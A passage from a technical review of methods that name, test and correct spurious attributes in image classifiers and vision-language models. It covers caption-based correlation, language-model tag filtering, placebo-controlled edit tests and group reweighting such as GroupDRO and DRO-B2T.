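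The reviewer also has to consider the task. Grey hair and receding hairlines both come with age, so they will often occur together in most collections of portraits. Zhang and colleagues still treat the correlation as spurious for a classifier of receding hairlines. Their results support this, since their classifier recognized more than 99% of receding hairlines with grey hair but only 18.6% of those with dark hair.

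The results also depend on how coarse the clusters are. When the distance threshold is loose enough to merge "eyeglasses" with "sunglasses", the correlation with "man" rises from 0.091 to 0.107. At a much looser threshold, men and women merge into a single "people" cluster, and the correlation between gender and glasses disappears from the list.

Errors in the captions may matter less because CSBD uses totals over the whole dataset. Zhang and colleagues compared 20 features from the MS-COCO captions with the dataset's object labels. Caption mentions of a feature agreed only moderately with the labels, with a correlation of 0.545. The co-occurrence measurements agreed better, with a correlation of 0.781. But with so few features, the 95% confidence intervals are very wide (0.15 to 0.94 and 0.42 to 1.0, respectively), so this is weak evidence that the errors cancel out.

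*BiasEdit* (2026) replaces the ranking by phi with two statistical conditions. A vision-language model extracts keywords from each image, and an attribute must both depend statistically on the class and be highly informative about it. The second condition is meant to exclude rare attributes that pass the dependence test but are not a real problem. *ConceptScope* (2025) looks for biases in the training images themselves, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks image embeddings into separate concepts. Statistics alone cannot exclude core features, which are often the most informative attributes.

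### Tags filtered by a language model

*MAVias* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to judge which tags are relevant to a class. The Recognize Anything Model tags every training image. Its tags include actions such as "fly" and "perch", which CSBD would miss because it extracts only noun phrases. GPT-4o then receives a class name and 100 tags at a time, because it overlooked some tags in tests with longer lists.

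*MAVias* prompts GPT-4o to return only the tags that are relevant to a class, and treats all the others as potential biases. The prompt defines a tag as relevant if it describes the object or an essential part of it, including its physical components and essential behaviours. Backgrounds, lighting, textures and other objects are irrelevant, and so are colours unless they define the class. For the class "bee", the prompt lists "wing" and "buzz" as relevant and "flower" and "blue" as irrelevant. If GPT-4o omits a core feature, the method treats that feature as a potential bias too.

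Sarridis and colleagues checked GPT-4o's selections against tags sorted by hand. Precision is the share of the tags it selected that were relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant tags that it selected. In the UrbanCars benchmark, both the background and a nearby object correlate with the type of car.

| Dataset | Precision | Recall | Relevant tags treated as bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 96.1% | 79.0% | 21.0% |
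| CelebA | 81.8% | 75.0% | 25.0% |
| UrbanCars | 89.2% | 71.7% | 28.3% |

If GPT-4o wrongly accepts a tag as relevant, the debiasing leaves a possible shortcut unaddressed, but if it misses a relevant tag, the method trains the classifier not to rely on a core feature. The second error is more common on all three datasets, where GPT-4o misses between a fifth and two sevenths of the relevant tags.

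Some tags in the published lists are plainly misplaced. "Swim" is among the top ten irrelevant tags for fish, although the prompt defines essential behaviours as relevant. The waterbird list includes "goose", and the landbird list includes "blue jay".

Others are arguable. "Perch" is high on the list for landbirds and "fly" on the list for waterbirds, which Sarridis and colleagues interpret as a bias in how people photographed the birds. But many landbirds have feet suited to gripping branches, so perching is partly a matter of anatomy. In Waterbirds, a cut-out bird also keeps its posture when pasted onto a new background, so posture should be as good a clue in the test set as in the training set. Whether a classifier should use posture depends on where people will use the classifier, which can't be determined from the class name.

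Fur raises a similar problem. In ImageNet9, which sorts ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, "fur" is on the irrelevant list for carnivores. Fur is part of the animal, but dogs and primates, which are separate classes, have it too. The list for dogs includes "brown", "white" and "black", which is sensible because dogs come in many colours. But "white" is also on the list for waterbirds, and plumage colour can help identify a bird.

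These errors seem to do little harm on Waterbirds. A classifier trained against the irrelevant tags reached 93.7% worst-group accuracy, and replacing GPT-4o with four smaller open models gave between 91.9% and 93.6%. With only 30% of the tag vocabulary, worst-group accuracy was 91.1%, but it fell to 79.4% with 20%. A smaller vocabulary can work probably because many tags describe the same background, so "water", "sea" and "pond" can replace a missing "lake". A shortcut that only one or two tags describe would be easier to miss.

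On ImageNet9 test images that show the object on a black background, the debiased classifier scored 91.9%, compared with 93.1% for ordinary training. Sarridis and colleagues suggest that the ordinary classifier benefits from biases in the object itself, such as its colour. Another possible explanation is that the method suppressed some core features, since the irrelevant tags included "fur" and "swim".

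A tag that is irrelevant to the class may have no effect on a classifier. So when Sarridis and colleagues construct test groups, they train an ordinary classifier and keep only the irrelevant tags for which it is more accurate than on the whole dataset. This removes many tags that make no difference, but it is an indirect test. For example, "close-up" is on the list for insects, and a classifier may do better on close-ups because the insect is easier to see.

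### Class names alone

In *PRISM*, Molahasani, Motamedi and colleagues (2025) name attributes without any images. They give a language model the class names and ask for potential biases in zero-shot classification with CLIP. In a second prompt, they ask for scene descriptions with gaps for the class and the attribute, and give pandas, camels, bamboo and deserts as an example. Filling the gaps with every combination produces sentences about both a camel in a desert and a camel among bamboo. PRISM uses these sentences to reduce the attributes' influence on CLIP's embeddings.

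Language models are trained to predict the next word, so a model that has often seen "desert" near "camel" gives "desert" a high probability when the text is about camels, whether or not deserts are part of what makes an animal a camel. Molahasani and colleagues use such associations in place of those in images, assuming that the two are similar enough.

To test this, they had CLIP classify written descriptions of birds in various places. Its worst-group accuracy was 33.1%, similar to the 38.3% it achieved on photographs, and they conclude that the same kind of bias appears in both. However, the worst group was different in each case, and the group with 33.1% accuracy on text had 87.6% on photographs. CLIP seems to make mistakes about backgrounds in both cases, but a list based on text could include the wrong combinations of bird and background.

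The results also vary a great deal with the language model. On CelebA, CLIP's worst-group accuracy without any debiasing was 72.8%. With PRISM it was:

| Language model | Worst-group accuracy | Change from plain CLIP (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 58.9% | −13.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 (8B) | 68.3% | −4.5 |
| o1 | 77.9% | +5.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 81.6% | +8.8 |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | +11.2 |

Two of the five models lowered worst-group accuracy compared with no debiasing. Molahasani and colleagues conclude that more capable models give better results, but GPT-4o mini beat o1, a stronger reasoning model. All five date from early 2025 or before, so the ranking may not hold for current models. The benchmarks also suit this approach, because the word "waterbird" nearly names the spurious attribute and the association between blond hair and women is a familiar stereotype.

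Language models also produce spurious attributes without being asked to. In *Black Sheep in the Herd*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) examined the lists of visual attributes that some methods use to help CLIP recognize a class. When asked what a mountain bike looks like, a language model listed wheels and a handle, but also trees and a road. Tian and colleagues manually compared the attributes for four datasets of aircraft, scenes, flowers and textures with sample images and outside references. They judged 6.06% of those written by a language model to be spurious.

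Tian and colleagues then tried to prevent spurious attributes with instructions such as "Only focus on ___ itself" and "Do not describe other than ___", placed before or after the original prompt. The average share of spurious attributes fell only to 5.76%. They suspect the cause is the training text, in which people often describe an object's surroundings rather than its parts.

The few spurious attributes lowered the scores. With the original lists, a version of CLIP adapted to half of the classes in each dataset scored 66.1% on the other half. The added instructions raised this to 66.3%, and removing the spurious attributes by hand raised it to 67.7%. On test images without the spurious attributes, removing them from the lists raised the score much more, from 44.7% to 52.4%.

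Removing spurious attributes can also lower accuracy. When Tian and colleagues took them out of the descriptions for two zero-shot methods, average accuracy over seven datasets fell from 66.6% to 65.8% for one and from 67.7% to 66.8% for the other. The test photographs presumably contain many of the usual backgrounds, so mentioning them helps. An attribute that improves accuracy on ordinary test images may therefore still be spurious.

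A more basic limitation of using class names is that spurious attributes differ between datasets. Tian and colleagues give the example of vehicles, which might be on a highway in one dataset and in a parking lot in another. A language model can list wheels and doors from the class name because they would be relevant in both datasets, but it can't tell from the name where the vehicles were photographed.

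Their own method therefore gives GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images, some training photographs of each class and prompts it to list the visible attributes and label each as part of the object or not. Attributes that are not part of the object could still be there by chance, so the method also fits a concept bottleneck model to scores for how well each attribute matches the image. Such an attribute counts as spurious if its weight in this model is higher than that of at least one core attribute. For "mountain bike", the spurious attributes include trees, a road and a swamp.

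This procedure checks the images, the meaning of the class and the effect on a prediction, so it goes further than a list of correlations or irrelevant tags. But the weights belong to a new linear model built on CLIP's embeddings, so a different classifier trained on the same photographs could ignore the trees and rely on something else.

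## Testing whether the model relies on a named attribute

A classifier may not use an attribute that someone has named, so a reliance test measures whether the model's output depends on it. The weakest tests compare the attribute's name with the images the model gets wrong. The strongest tests change the attribute in an image and record the effect on the output.

### Similarity to misclassified images

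B2T, which takes keywords from the captions of a classifier's errors, ranks them by what Kim and colleagues call the CLIP score. For a keyword $a$ and the validation images $D$ of one class, the score is

$$s(a;D)=\text{sim}(a,D_{\text{wrong}})-\text{sim}(a,D_{\text{correct}}),\qquad \text{sim}(a,D)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\cos\big(f_{\text{image}}(x),f_{\text{text}}(a)\big)$$

The score is positive if the word matches the misclassified images of the class better than the correctly classified ones. The published scores are probably multiplied by 100, because some exceed 2, the largest possible difference between two cosines.

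Among the waterbirds, "bamboo" has a CLIP score of 2.85, while "bird", which fits every image, scores −0.09. Kim and colleagues compare these scores with what they call subgroup accuracy, which is 0.29 for "bamboo". This is an AUROC (area under the ROC curve), not the share of images classified correctly. Here it is the probability that a random correctly classified waterbird matches "bamboo" better than a random misclassified one. A value of 0.5 would mean that the word is unrelated to the errors. At 0.29, the misclassified image is the better match in 71% of pairs. Across the keywords, the CLIP score and subgroup accuracy have a correlation of −0.95, which Kim and colleagues take as evidence that the score reflects how severe a bias is.

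Much of that correlation is built in, because both measures compare the same two sets of images using the same kind of CLIP similarity, one by the difference in averages and the other by ranks. A more independent check is the classifier's accuracy on images whose captions contain the keyword. In the published lists of 20 keywords per class, the correlation between this accuracy and the CLIP score works out at only −0.06 for waterbirds and −0.57 for landbirds. Part of the difference comes from rare keywords. Without "area" and "great bird", which both have 0% accuracy, the correlation for waterbirds is −0.40. But among the landbird keywords, accuracy is as low with "species in flight" (44.4%), which has a CLIP score of −0.92, as with "ocean", which scores 3.41.

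The ranking of the keywords does not depend much on the scoring model. Kim and colleagues repeated the calculation with three other vision-language models:

| Class | Keyword | CLIP | BLIP | BLIP-2 | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond | man | 1.06 | 1.19 | 4.04 | 2.23 |
| Blond | player | 0.35 | 0.74 | 2.67 | 1.30 |
| Blond | face | −0.28 | 0.49 | 1.46 | 0.44 |
| Blond | actress | −1.63 | −1.68 | −4.25 | −2.48 |
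| Waterbird | bamboo forest | 3.61 | 5.22 | 9.85 | 4.68 |
| Waterbird | woods | 2.24 | 3.47 | 7.08 | 4.43 |
| Waterbird | bird | −0.09 | −0.03 | −0.70 | 0.67 |
| Waterbird | pond | −0.27 | −0.92 | −1.69 | −0.63 |

All four models rank the words in the same order within each class, but their scores differ in size. Kim and colleagues keep keywords with a CLIP score above 1.0 when they define groups. With BLIP-2, the same threshold would also include "face", which every portrait shows.

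A high score indicates what the misclassified images look like, but the errors can have several causes. In ordinary photographs, birds in forests are more often in shade or partly hidden by branches, so a classifier could do badly on them even if it ignored the background. Unfamiliar images also produce high scores. On a version of ImageNet with artificial snow, "snow falling" scores 3.05, most likely because the snow obscures the objects. Wrong labels can also raise the score, as when an ImageNet photograph of a bee is labeled "fly".

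The score also doesn't show how much a shortcut matters, because it is an average over the errors, however many there are. A classifier with ten errors could score as high as one with a hundred if all the errors were in forests. This may be why the score for "forest" fell only from 2.27 to 1.97 when Kim and colleagues replaced the ordinary Waterbirds classifier with one trained by GroupDRO. The change was clearer on CelebA, where "man" was no longer among the keywords for blond celebrities.

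### Over-representation in a ranking

The CLIP score needs errors, and some uses of a model have no correct answers to compare with. If someone searches a photo collection for "a good person", no label says which pictures should come first. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, test for associations in such rankings. Their method captions a set of images with BLIP, has a language model extract objects and descriptions from the captions, and merges terms with the same meaning. The vision-language model under test then ranks the images by how well they match a query. For each attribute $e$, the method computes

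$$\Delta_{\text{obs}}(e)=p_{\text{obs}}^{\text{top}}(e)-p_{\text{obs}}^{\text{all}}(e)$$

where $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of captions that mention the attribute, among the top-ranked images or in the whole set. Parent and colleagues resample the images 1,000 times and keep attributes whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero, usually with a shift of at least five percentage points.

They tried the query "person" on FairFace, a collection of face photographs. Because every image shows a person, a neutral ranking would have about the same mix of people at the top as in the whole set. With the model AIMv2, captions mentioning an Asian woman were 18.7 points more common among the top images, and captions mentioning smiling were 12.3 points more common.

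To check that these associations belong to the models and not to one dataset, Parent and colleagues repeated the query on UTKFace, another collection of faces. For 14 of the 15 attribute-model pairs, the shift had the same direction on both datasets. The 15 pairs cover 12 attributes. In the exception, smiling was under-represented by 8.7 points on FairFace and over-represented by 2.0 points on UTKFace. Some of the agreements are also weak. For one CLIP model, the shift for "shirt" was 6.1 points on FairFace and 0.4 on UTKFace.

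The method's average AUROC of 0.93, taken over six queries on four datasets, measures how well the named attributes predict which images rank in the top 5% for a query. For each query, Parent and colleagues took the 16 attributes with the largest shifts, computed how well every image matched them, and trained a classifier on those scores. The result shows that the attributes describe the top of the ranking well, but not that 93% of them are real biases or that the method finds 93% of the biases. A core feature would help the prediction just as much as a spurious one. The AUROC also depends on the number of attributes used. For jewelry, it was 0.56 with two attributes, 0.75 with eight and 0.93 with sixteen.

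A ranking can favour smiling faces without the model responding to smiles. Smiling people may face the camera more often, or their photographs may be brighter. Parent and colleagues avoided this problem in one experiment by converting a random half of a set of television photographs to black and white, then having a CLIP model rank the whole set for the word "expensive". None of the top 20 images were black and white, which would happen about once in a million times if colour made no difference. Because the half was chosen at random, the two halves should otherwise be alike, so the missing colour is the likely cause. Smiles and shirts were not randomly assigned in this way.

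### When the captioner makes mistakes

The method counts attributes in captions, and captioners leave things out and make things up. Parent and colleagues show that this need not change the direction of a shift. Suppose the captioner mentions an attribute in a share $\alpha$ of the images that have it (the true-positive rate) and in a share $\beta$ of those that don't (the false-positive rate). If the true frequency is $p$, the expected share of captions that mention the attribute is

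$$p_{\text{obs}}=\alpha p+\beta(1-p)=\beta+(\alpha-\beta)\,p$$

Subtracting the value for the whole set from the value for the top images removes the first $\beta$ and leaves

$$\Delta_{\text{obs}}=(\alpha-\beta)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}$$

With $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$, a true shift of 20 points shows up as 10. The observed shift has the right direction as long as the captioner mentions the attribute more often when it is present than when it is absent. But it is only half the true size here, so a threshold of 5 observed points would exclude any true shift below 10.

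This result holds on average, and small samples add noise. Parent and colleagues also bound how far the observed shift can differ from its expected value. For the top 100 of 2,000 images, the bound is about 15 points at 95% confidence, and only two of the 15 shifts they checked on the second dataset exceed it. The bound is conservative, and the resampled intervals are narrower, but the proof alone guarantees the direction only for large shifts.

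The derivation also assumes that the captioner makes mistakes at the same rates in both sets. This may be false, because the images at the top of a ranking are often the clearest and most typical ones, where a captioner would notice more. Let $\alpha_{\text{top}}$ and $\alpha_{\text{all}}$ be the two true-positive rates, with the same $\beta$ for both sets. The observed shift becomes

$$\Delta_{\text{obs}}=(\alpha_{\text{all}}-\beta)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}+(\alpha_{\text{top}}-\alpha_{\text{all}})\,p_{\text{true}}^{\text{top}}$$

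Suppose an attribute is present in half of each set, so there is no true shift, and the captioner's true-positive rate is 0.8 among the top images and 0.6 overall. The second term is then $0.2\times0.5$, a false shift of 10 points. This error can also reverse the direction of the observed shift. With the same true-positive rates, if the attribute is present in 50% of the top images and 60% of all images, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the true shift is −10 points and the observed shift is +5.

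Resampling the images cannot reveal this error because each image keeps its caption. A second dataset may not reveal it either if the captioner is the same. Parent and colleagues compared captions with existing labels for types of jewelry and for happy faces, and the frequencies agreed closely, including when they used other captioners. For an attribute without labels, someone would have to check a sample of images from the top of the ranking and another from the whole set.

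### Changing the attribute

An experiment can separate an attribute from whatever usually accompanies it. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) have a language model plan and run such experiments. The language model proposes an attribute, generates and edits images, and reads the tested model's scores for them. To check its conclusion, it has an image generator produce two sets of pictures of the same kind of object, with the attribute in only one set. If the two sets' scores are too similar, it revises the conclusion and tries again. For a teddy bear detector, its first hypothesis was that the detector relied on educational settings, but children playing with the bear fitted the scores better. The language model also found that CLIP recognizes teachers partly by the classroom.

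An ordinary model's true shortcuts are unknown, so we usually can't tell how often such a test is right. Li and colleagues therefore built 130 models with known shortcuts, such as a bird detector that gives lower scores to birds that are not on a beach. The agent's conclusions improved with more rounds of experiments on these models. But two sets of generated pictures can differ in more than the intended attribute; for example, a teacher may appear smaller outdoors than in a classroom. Editing a single image and comparing it with the original keeps more of the picture constant.

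PEEL, the method of Alavi, does this and measures the change in the logit margin. With two classes, the margin $m(x)$ is the model's raw score for one class minus its score for the other. For an edit of type $t$ that turns image $x_i$ into $x_i^{(t)}$, the measure is

$$\hat\Delta_t=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|m(x_i^{(t)})-m(x_i)\big|$$

A change in the margin can reveal reliance on an attribute even when the predicted label stays the same. Alavi trained networks on images with eight artificial shortcuts, such as a coloured tint and a border. Changing one shortcut rarely changed the prediction, because the other seven still indicated the original class. A test that counted changed predictions found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while the margin test found all eight.

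Testing many attributes makes false alarms likely. With 16 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 56%. PEEL uses Holm's correction, which sorts the $p$-values and compares the smallest with $0.05/16$, the next with $0.05/15$ and so on, stopping at the first that is too large. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, provided each test is sound.

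### Why the test needs a placebo

The individual tests were flawed at first. Alavi compared each edit with a slight change in brightness and a slight blur, but replacing a whole background disturbs an image far more than a change in brightness does, so the comparison was unfair for smaller effects. The result for landbirds in Waterbirds was not in doubt, because swapping their background lowered the margin by 9.9 on average, compared with 0.01 for brightness and 3.0 for blur.

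The choice of images made this worse. When PEEL takes its candidate attributes from the model's mistakes, it removes the attribute from the images with the highest margins and adds it to those with the lowest. An extremely high margin has little room to rise, so almost any large edit will tend to lower it. Likewise, almost any large edit will tend to raise an extremely low margin. An edit can therefore seem to have the predicted effect even if the model ignores the attribute.

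A placebo edit has the same side effects but leaves the attribute as it was. For the background, the placebo replaces one forest with another forest. For a watermark, it moves the watermark to a different place. Alavi found that the original test "confirmed" 10 of 30 such placebos. He then required each edit to beat the placebo as well as the brightness change and the blur:

| What the test examined | Confirmed with brightness and blur | Confirmed with the placebo added |
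|---|---|---|
| A second placebo in place of the real edit | 14 of 64 | 0 of 64 |
| Attributes that retraining had already dealt with | 9 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Real edits in the first round | 34 of 34 | 34 of 34 |

The middle row matters because PEEL alternates between testing and retraining until the test finds nothing new, and false confirmations make a shortcut that is already fixed look unsolved. With the placebo, the test may be too strict. In 128 comparisons where a second placebo replaced the real edit, none had a $p$-value below 0.05, although a perfectly calibrated test would produce about six. Alavi added the placebo only after seeing the first results, so its success needs to be replicated on new data.

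The last row provides little evidence of how well the test rejects wrong guesses, because in these experiments a language model matched each description to one of a few known edits, and nearly all of those edits changed a real shortcut. "A seaside setting", "vegetation" and "bamboo" all led to the same background swap and received the same result. The test confirmed that the classifier relied on the background, but it did not show which of these words described the background best.

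Placebos can also change the interpretation of a result. In *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, Xu (2026) lightened or darkened the skin in photographs of faces to test four models that rate image quality. Two of the models, LAION-Aesthetics and PickScore, gave lower ratings whether the skin was lightened or darkened, but the same change in lightness outside the skin lowered their ratings by a similar amount. The ratio of the two effects was 0.81 for LAION-Aesthetics and 1.22 for PickScore, and neither differed significantly from 1. These two models seem to have penalized the alteration itself rather than responded to skin tone.

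The results also depended on the source of the images. On computer-generated faces, LAION-Aesthetics appeared to give higher scores to darker skin. On 210 real faces, the difference was reversed and less than a sixth as large. Results from reliance tests on generated pictures may therefore not hold for photographs, which is a reason to be cautious about the agent's findings on teachers and teddy bears.

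If an edit fails to remove an attribute from a picture, a steady margin does not show that the model ignores that attribute. When Alavi used an image generator instead of exact edits, a validator approved most edits to the bird and car pictures, but only 14% to 43% of the approved edits changed the true background. None of the three editors he tried could reliably add or remove a watermark. Some placebo edits also changed the background by accident, which makes real effects harder to detect.

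### What human review adds

An experiment can show that a model uses an attribute, but even a perfect one can't show that it shouldn't. When PEEL replaced the bird with one of the other class, the margin also moved a lot, as it should. Excluding that edit required a check on whether the label still fit the picture. A person can judge this from the meaning of the class, and can also notice that a photograph has the wrong label or that two attributes changed at once.

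Kim and colleagues intend B2T to assist people, who make the final judgement, with a second check on their decisions. Parent and colleagues likewise say their method does not replace human judgement in high-stakes uses, because frequency alone does not show whether an association is harmful. In practice, the review is often automatic. Alavi, for example, used known image masks where they existed and other models elsewhere, with no human audit.

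Reviewers usually see only a sample of the edits. If they inspect 50 random edits and find no bad ones, up to 5.8% of all the edits could still be bad, at 95% confidence. Reviewers also can't tell from a picture which parts of it a classifier uses. A person who sees a forest behind a misclassified duck is likely to blame the forest, whether or not the classifier responded to it.

People can also report changes that aren't there. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) measures this by asking labellers whether a modification affected how well an image edit followed its instruction. Some of the 180 items are placebos, in which the modified image was only saved again, with no visible change, and the labellers don't know which ones. The share of placebos they mark as affected gives an error rate for the labellers.

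## Turning names into group labels for reweighted training

Giving more weight to training images whose background is unusual for their class can make a classifier rely less on the background. GroupDRO does this, but it needs group labels. Once an attribute has been named, a model can check each image for it, and the result, combined with the image's class, gives an inferred group label such as "waterbird on land".

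### From a word to a group label

Kim and colleagues use CLIP as a zero-shot classifier for this check. They put the high-scoring keywords, such as "forest" and "woods", into sentences like "a photo of a bird in the forest". Land and water each get many sentences with varied wording, and the image gets the background whose sentences are closest:

$$\hat a(x)=\arg\max_a\ \cos\big(f_{\text{image}}(x),\,t_a\big),\qquad \hat g(x)=\big(y,\hat a(x)\big)$$

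Here $t_a$ is the text embedding for attribute value $a$, and $y$ is the class. The class comes from the dataset, so the labelling model can only get the attribute wrong. For CelebA, the sentences for one group contain "man" or "male", and those for the other group leave the word out, so the keyword doesn't need an opposite.

The other way is to search each image's caption for the attribute's name. This method labels an image as having a forest if the caption mentions a forest or a synonym. But a caption may mention only the bird, and the method then labels the image as having no forest even if there is one. CLIP makes a different kind of error because it assigns every image one of the listed backgrounds, even when none of them fits, as with a duck on a muddy bank.

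### How labelling errors change the weights

The simplest way to use the labels is resampling, which shows the network each group within a class equally often. Suppose there are 100 waterbird images, 95 on water and 5 on land. Each group gets half of the total sampling weight, so each land image gets 10% and each water image about 0.53%, a ratio of 19 to 1.

If the labelling model mislabels 5 of the water images as land, the inferred land group has 10 images, which share half of the total weight at 5% each. The real land images together then fall from half of the total weight to a quarter, although 95 of the 100 labels are right. The opposite error does less damage. If the model puts one of the five land images in the water group, the other four share half of the weight, so the land images together still have slightly more than 50%, but training depends more heavily on those four.

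The share of images assigned to the small group that belong there matters more than the overall accuracy of the labels. The Waterbirds training set has 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 on land. A model that mislabelled 5% of the first group as being on land would add 53 wrong images to the second, almost as many as the real ones.

GroupDRO has a similar weakness, because it compares the average losses of the groups. If the real land images have a loss of 2.0 and the wrongly included ones 0.1, an evenly mixed group averages 1.05. The group may still get extra weight, but half of its images don't need it. The damage may be smaller in practice, because CLIP is most likely to mislabel pictures in which the water is hard to see, and a classifier that relies on water may get those wrong too.

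### Inferred labels compared with the original ones

Kim and colleagues trained a network with GroupDRO on the inferred labels, a combination they call DRO-B2T. Its worst-group accuracy was 90.7% on Waterbirds and 90.4% on CelebA, compared with 89.9% and 90.0% for GroupDRO with the datasets' own group labels. They suggest that noise in the original annotations may explain why the inferred labels did better.

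The two differences may not need an explanation, since neither is meaningful given the reported uncertainties of 0.3 and 1.3 points on Waterbirds and 0.9 and 1.5 points on CelebA. The 0.4-point difference on CelebA amounts to less than one of the 180 blond men in the test set. Kim and colleagues also took the comparison figures from another paper. Sagawa and colleagues, who introduced the algorithm, got 91.4% on Waterbirds, which is better than DRO-B2T. Park, Jeong and Moon (2023) trained it themselves for *TLDR* and got 88.2%.

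The Waterbirds labels are also unlikely to be noisy, because they record the type of background photograph onto which Sagawa and colleagues pasted each bird. Some could still be misleading, for example if a photograph of a lake shows mostly trees. Correcting the labels by hand and retraining would test this directly, but Kim and colleagues did not do so.

The paper's own results on a third dataset, MetaShift, suggest the opposite. One version of the dataset has cats that are mostly indoors and dogs that are mostly outdoors, and another has ten classes. The table shows worst-group accuracy for different minority-group weights, where a lower weight means a stronger correlation.

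| Classes | Minority weight | Ordinary training | DRO-B2T | GroupDRO with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 50.0% | 74.5% | 77.8% |
| 2 | 6% | 47.9% | 69.9% | 70.6% |
| 2 | 1% | 37.5% | 51.6% | 52.6% |
| 10 | 12% | 68.6% | 70.1% | 68.8% |
| 10 | 6% | 67.0% | 69.3% | 70.7% |
| 10 | 1% | 63.2% | 65.2% | 66.3% |

The true labels did better than the inferred ones in five of the six settings, though usually only slightly. Inferred labels seem nearly as good as true ones when the attribute is as easy to see as a background.

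A useless keyword may do little harm. When Kim and colleagues added "face" to "man" on CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 90.0%, compared with 90.4% without it. They argue that a meaningless word only splits the data at random. That is reasonable for one extra word, but many would split the data into very small groups, whose average losses are unreliable.

Kim and colleagues used worst-group accuracy on the validation set to choose the learning rate, the other settings and when to stop training. They don't state whether the groups in that set came from human labels or from CLIP, so DRO-B2T may still depend on human group labels.

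### Resampling from captions

CSBD, the method of Zhang and colleagues that looks for correlated phrases in captions, corrects a correlation by resampling. Let $y=1$ if an image has the target feature, such as a cat, and $s=1$ if it has the spurious one, such as a couch. CSBD takes both from the captions and chooses new sampling probabilities $P'$ such that

$$P'(s=1\mid y=0)=P'(s=1\mid y=1)$$

The two features are then independent, so their phi coefficient is zero. Suppose 200 of 500 cat images (40%) show a couch, but only 50 of 500 images without a cat (10%) do. Giving those 50 images six times their weight makes the shares equal, since $300/(300+450)=40\%$. The four groups don't have to be the same size.

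The next table gives worst-group accuracy for six of the twelve tasks that Zhang and colleagues tried. The baselines are four methods that search for biased images without using text.

| Target | Spurious feature | Ordinary training | Best rival | CSBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TV | Chair | 72.6% | 82.1% | 84.2% |
| Umbrella | People | 76.1% | 77.7% | 81.4% |
| Cat | Couch | 84.9% | 88.4% | 90.6% |
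| Kite | People | 93.7% | 94.1% | 94.5% |
| Young | Eyeglasses | 65.2% | 64.6% | 65.5% |
| Receding hairline | Grey hair | 18.6% | 35.1% | 33.7% |

CSBD had the best worst-group accuracy on every task except receding hairlines, where a rival scored higher, at 35.1%, but had an average accuracy of 52.1%, compared with 68.0% for CSBD. On "young", CSBD gained only 0.3 points, even though the worst group was more than 16 points below the average before resampling. The correlation with eyeglasses may not be the main cause of that gap, or the captions may not have mentioned glasses reliably.

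The weights don't have to be exact. For cats and couches, Zhang and colleagues halved the extra weight of the images that CSBD oversamples, and worst-group accuracy was 88.1%. Doubling it instead gave 90.4%, almost the same as with the calculated weights. But scaling every weight this way is a milder error than giving weight to the wrong images. Zhang and colleagues used human labels of the spurious features only for evaluation, not to choose CSBD's settings, though a person did review which correlations to correct.

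### Relabelling by the classifier's behaviour

With many attributes, defining a group for every combination soon becomes impractical. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2024), in *Learning Robust Classifiers with Self-Guided Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, instead group images by the attributes that seem to affect the classifier. Their method, Learning beyond Classes (LBC), captions the training images and keeps the nouns and adjectives that occur at least ten times, 144 words for Waterbirds. Each pair of a word $a$ and a class $c$ gets a spuriousness score:

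$$\gamma(a,c)=\tanh\left|\log\frac{\text{accuracy on class } c \text{ with } a}{\text{accuracy on class } c \text{ without } a}\right|$$

If the classifier is right on 60% of the waterbirds whose captions mention a forest and 95% of the others, the score is 0.43. The score is 0 if the two accuracies are equal. The absolute value matters because an attribute can either lower or raise accuracy. For example, "pool" has one of the highest scores for landbirds because a pool makes the classifier more likely to answer "waterbird".

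LBC then represents each image as a list of scores, one for each word, with zeros for words not in the image's caption. A clustering algorithm sorts these lists into three clusters, and each combination of cluster and class becomes a new label, so two classes give six labels. LBC replaces the network's last layer with one that predicts all six, and samples the clusters within each class equally often. At test time, any of the three waterbird labels counts as "waterbird". The background may help the network choose between clusters, but it predicts the class poorly if both classes have clusters with water. LBC recalculates the scores and clusters after each round of training, because a network that stops using one shortcut may start using another.

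A wrong word in a caption can still be useful for grouping images if the captioner uses it consistently. In CelebA, the captioner often mentioned a Christmas tree where there was none, but those portraits had similar background colours, such as red. Portraits with "phone" in the caption showed people holding a hand near their face. Such words would mislead a person who took them as explanations, though.

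Like B2T's CLIP score, the spuriousness score can be high even if the classifier ignores the attribute, and a core feature can also score highly. Zheng and colleagues nevertheless reached 87.3% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 81.2% on CelebA without human group labels for training or model selection. On CelebA, training lowered the scores for the blond class but raised them for the non-blond class, so part of the reliance moved to that class.

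Language can also help find groups without naming the spurious attribute. In *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025) use the text encoder and the class names to find the directions in the embedding space that represent the classes. They remove these directions from the image embeddings and train a classifier on what is left. This classifier has to rely more on other properties, such as the background, so its mistakes help identify the minority images. They then use the resulting group labels to adapt a vision-language model by training only a small number of parameters.

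### Text in place of missing images

Reweighting cannot add variety to the training data. If only five training images show waterbirds on land, reweighting gives those five more influence but adds no new examples. Text can add variety, because a sentence about a waterbird in a forest is easy to write.

TLDR (text-based last-layer retraining) replaces the images in an existing method, DFR, with text. Many classifiers that rely on a shortcut have also learned the core features, and the problem is mainly how the last layer combines them. DFR therefore retrains only that layer, on a set of images with equally large groups. Park and colleagues do the same with sentences, but CLIP's text embeddings and the classifier's internal features are different kinds of vectors, so they need a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$ to convert one into the other.

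They fit these on the classifier's own training images, using CLIP's image embedding $z_{\text{image}}$ of each picture as input and the classifier's features as the target. To use the same conversion for text, they rely on the modality gap, the observation that the embeddings of an image and its caption differ by a nearly constant vector $g=z_{\text{image}}-z_{\text{text}}$. Converting the text embedding gives

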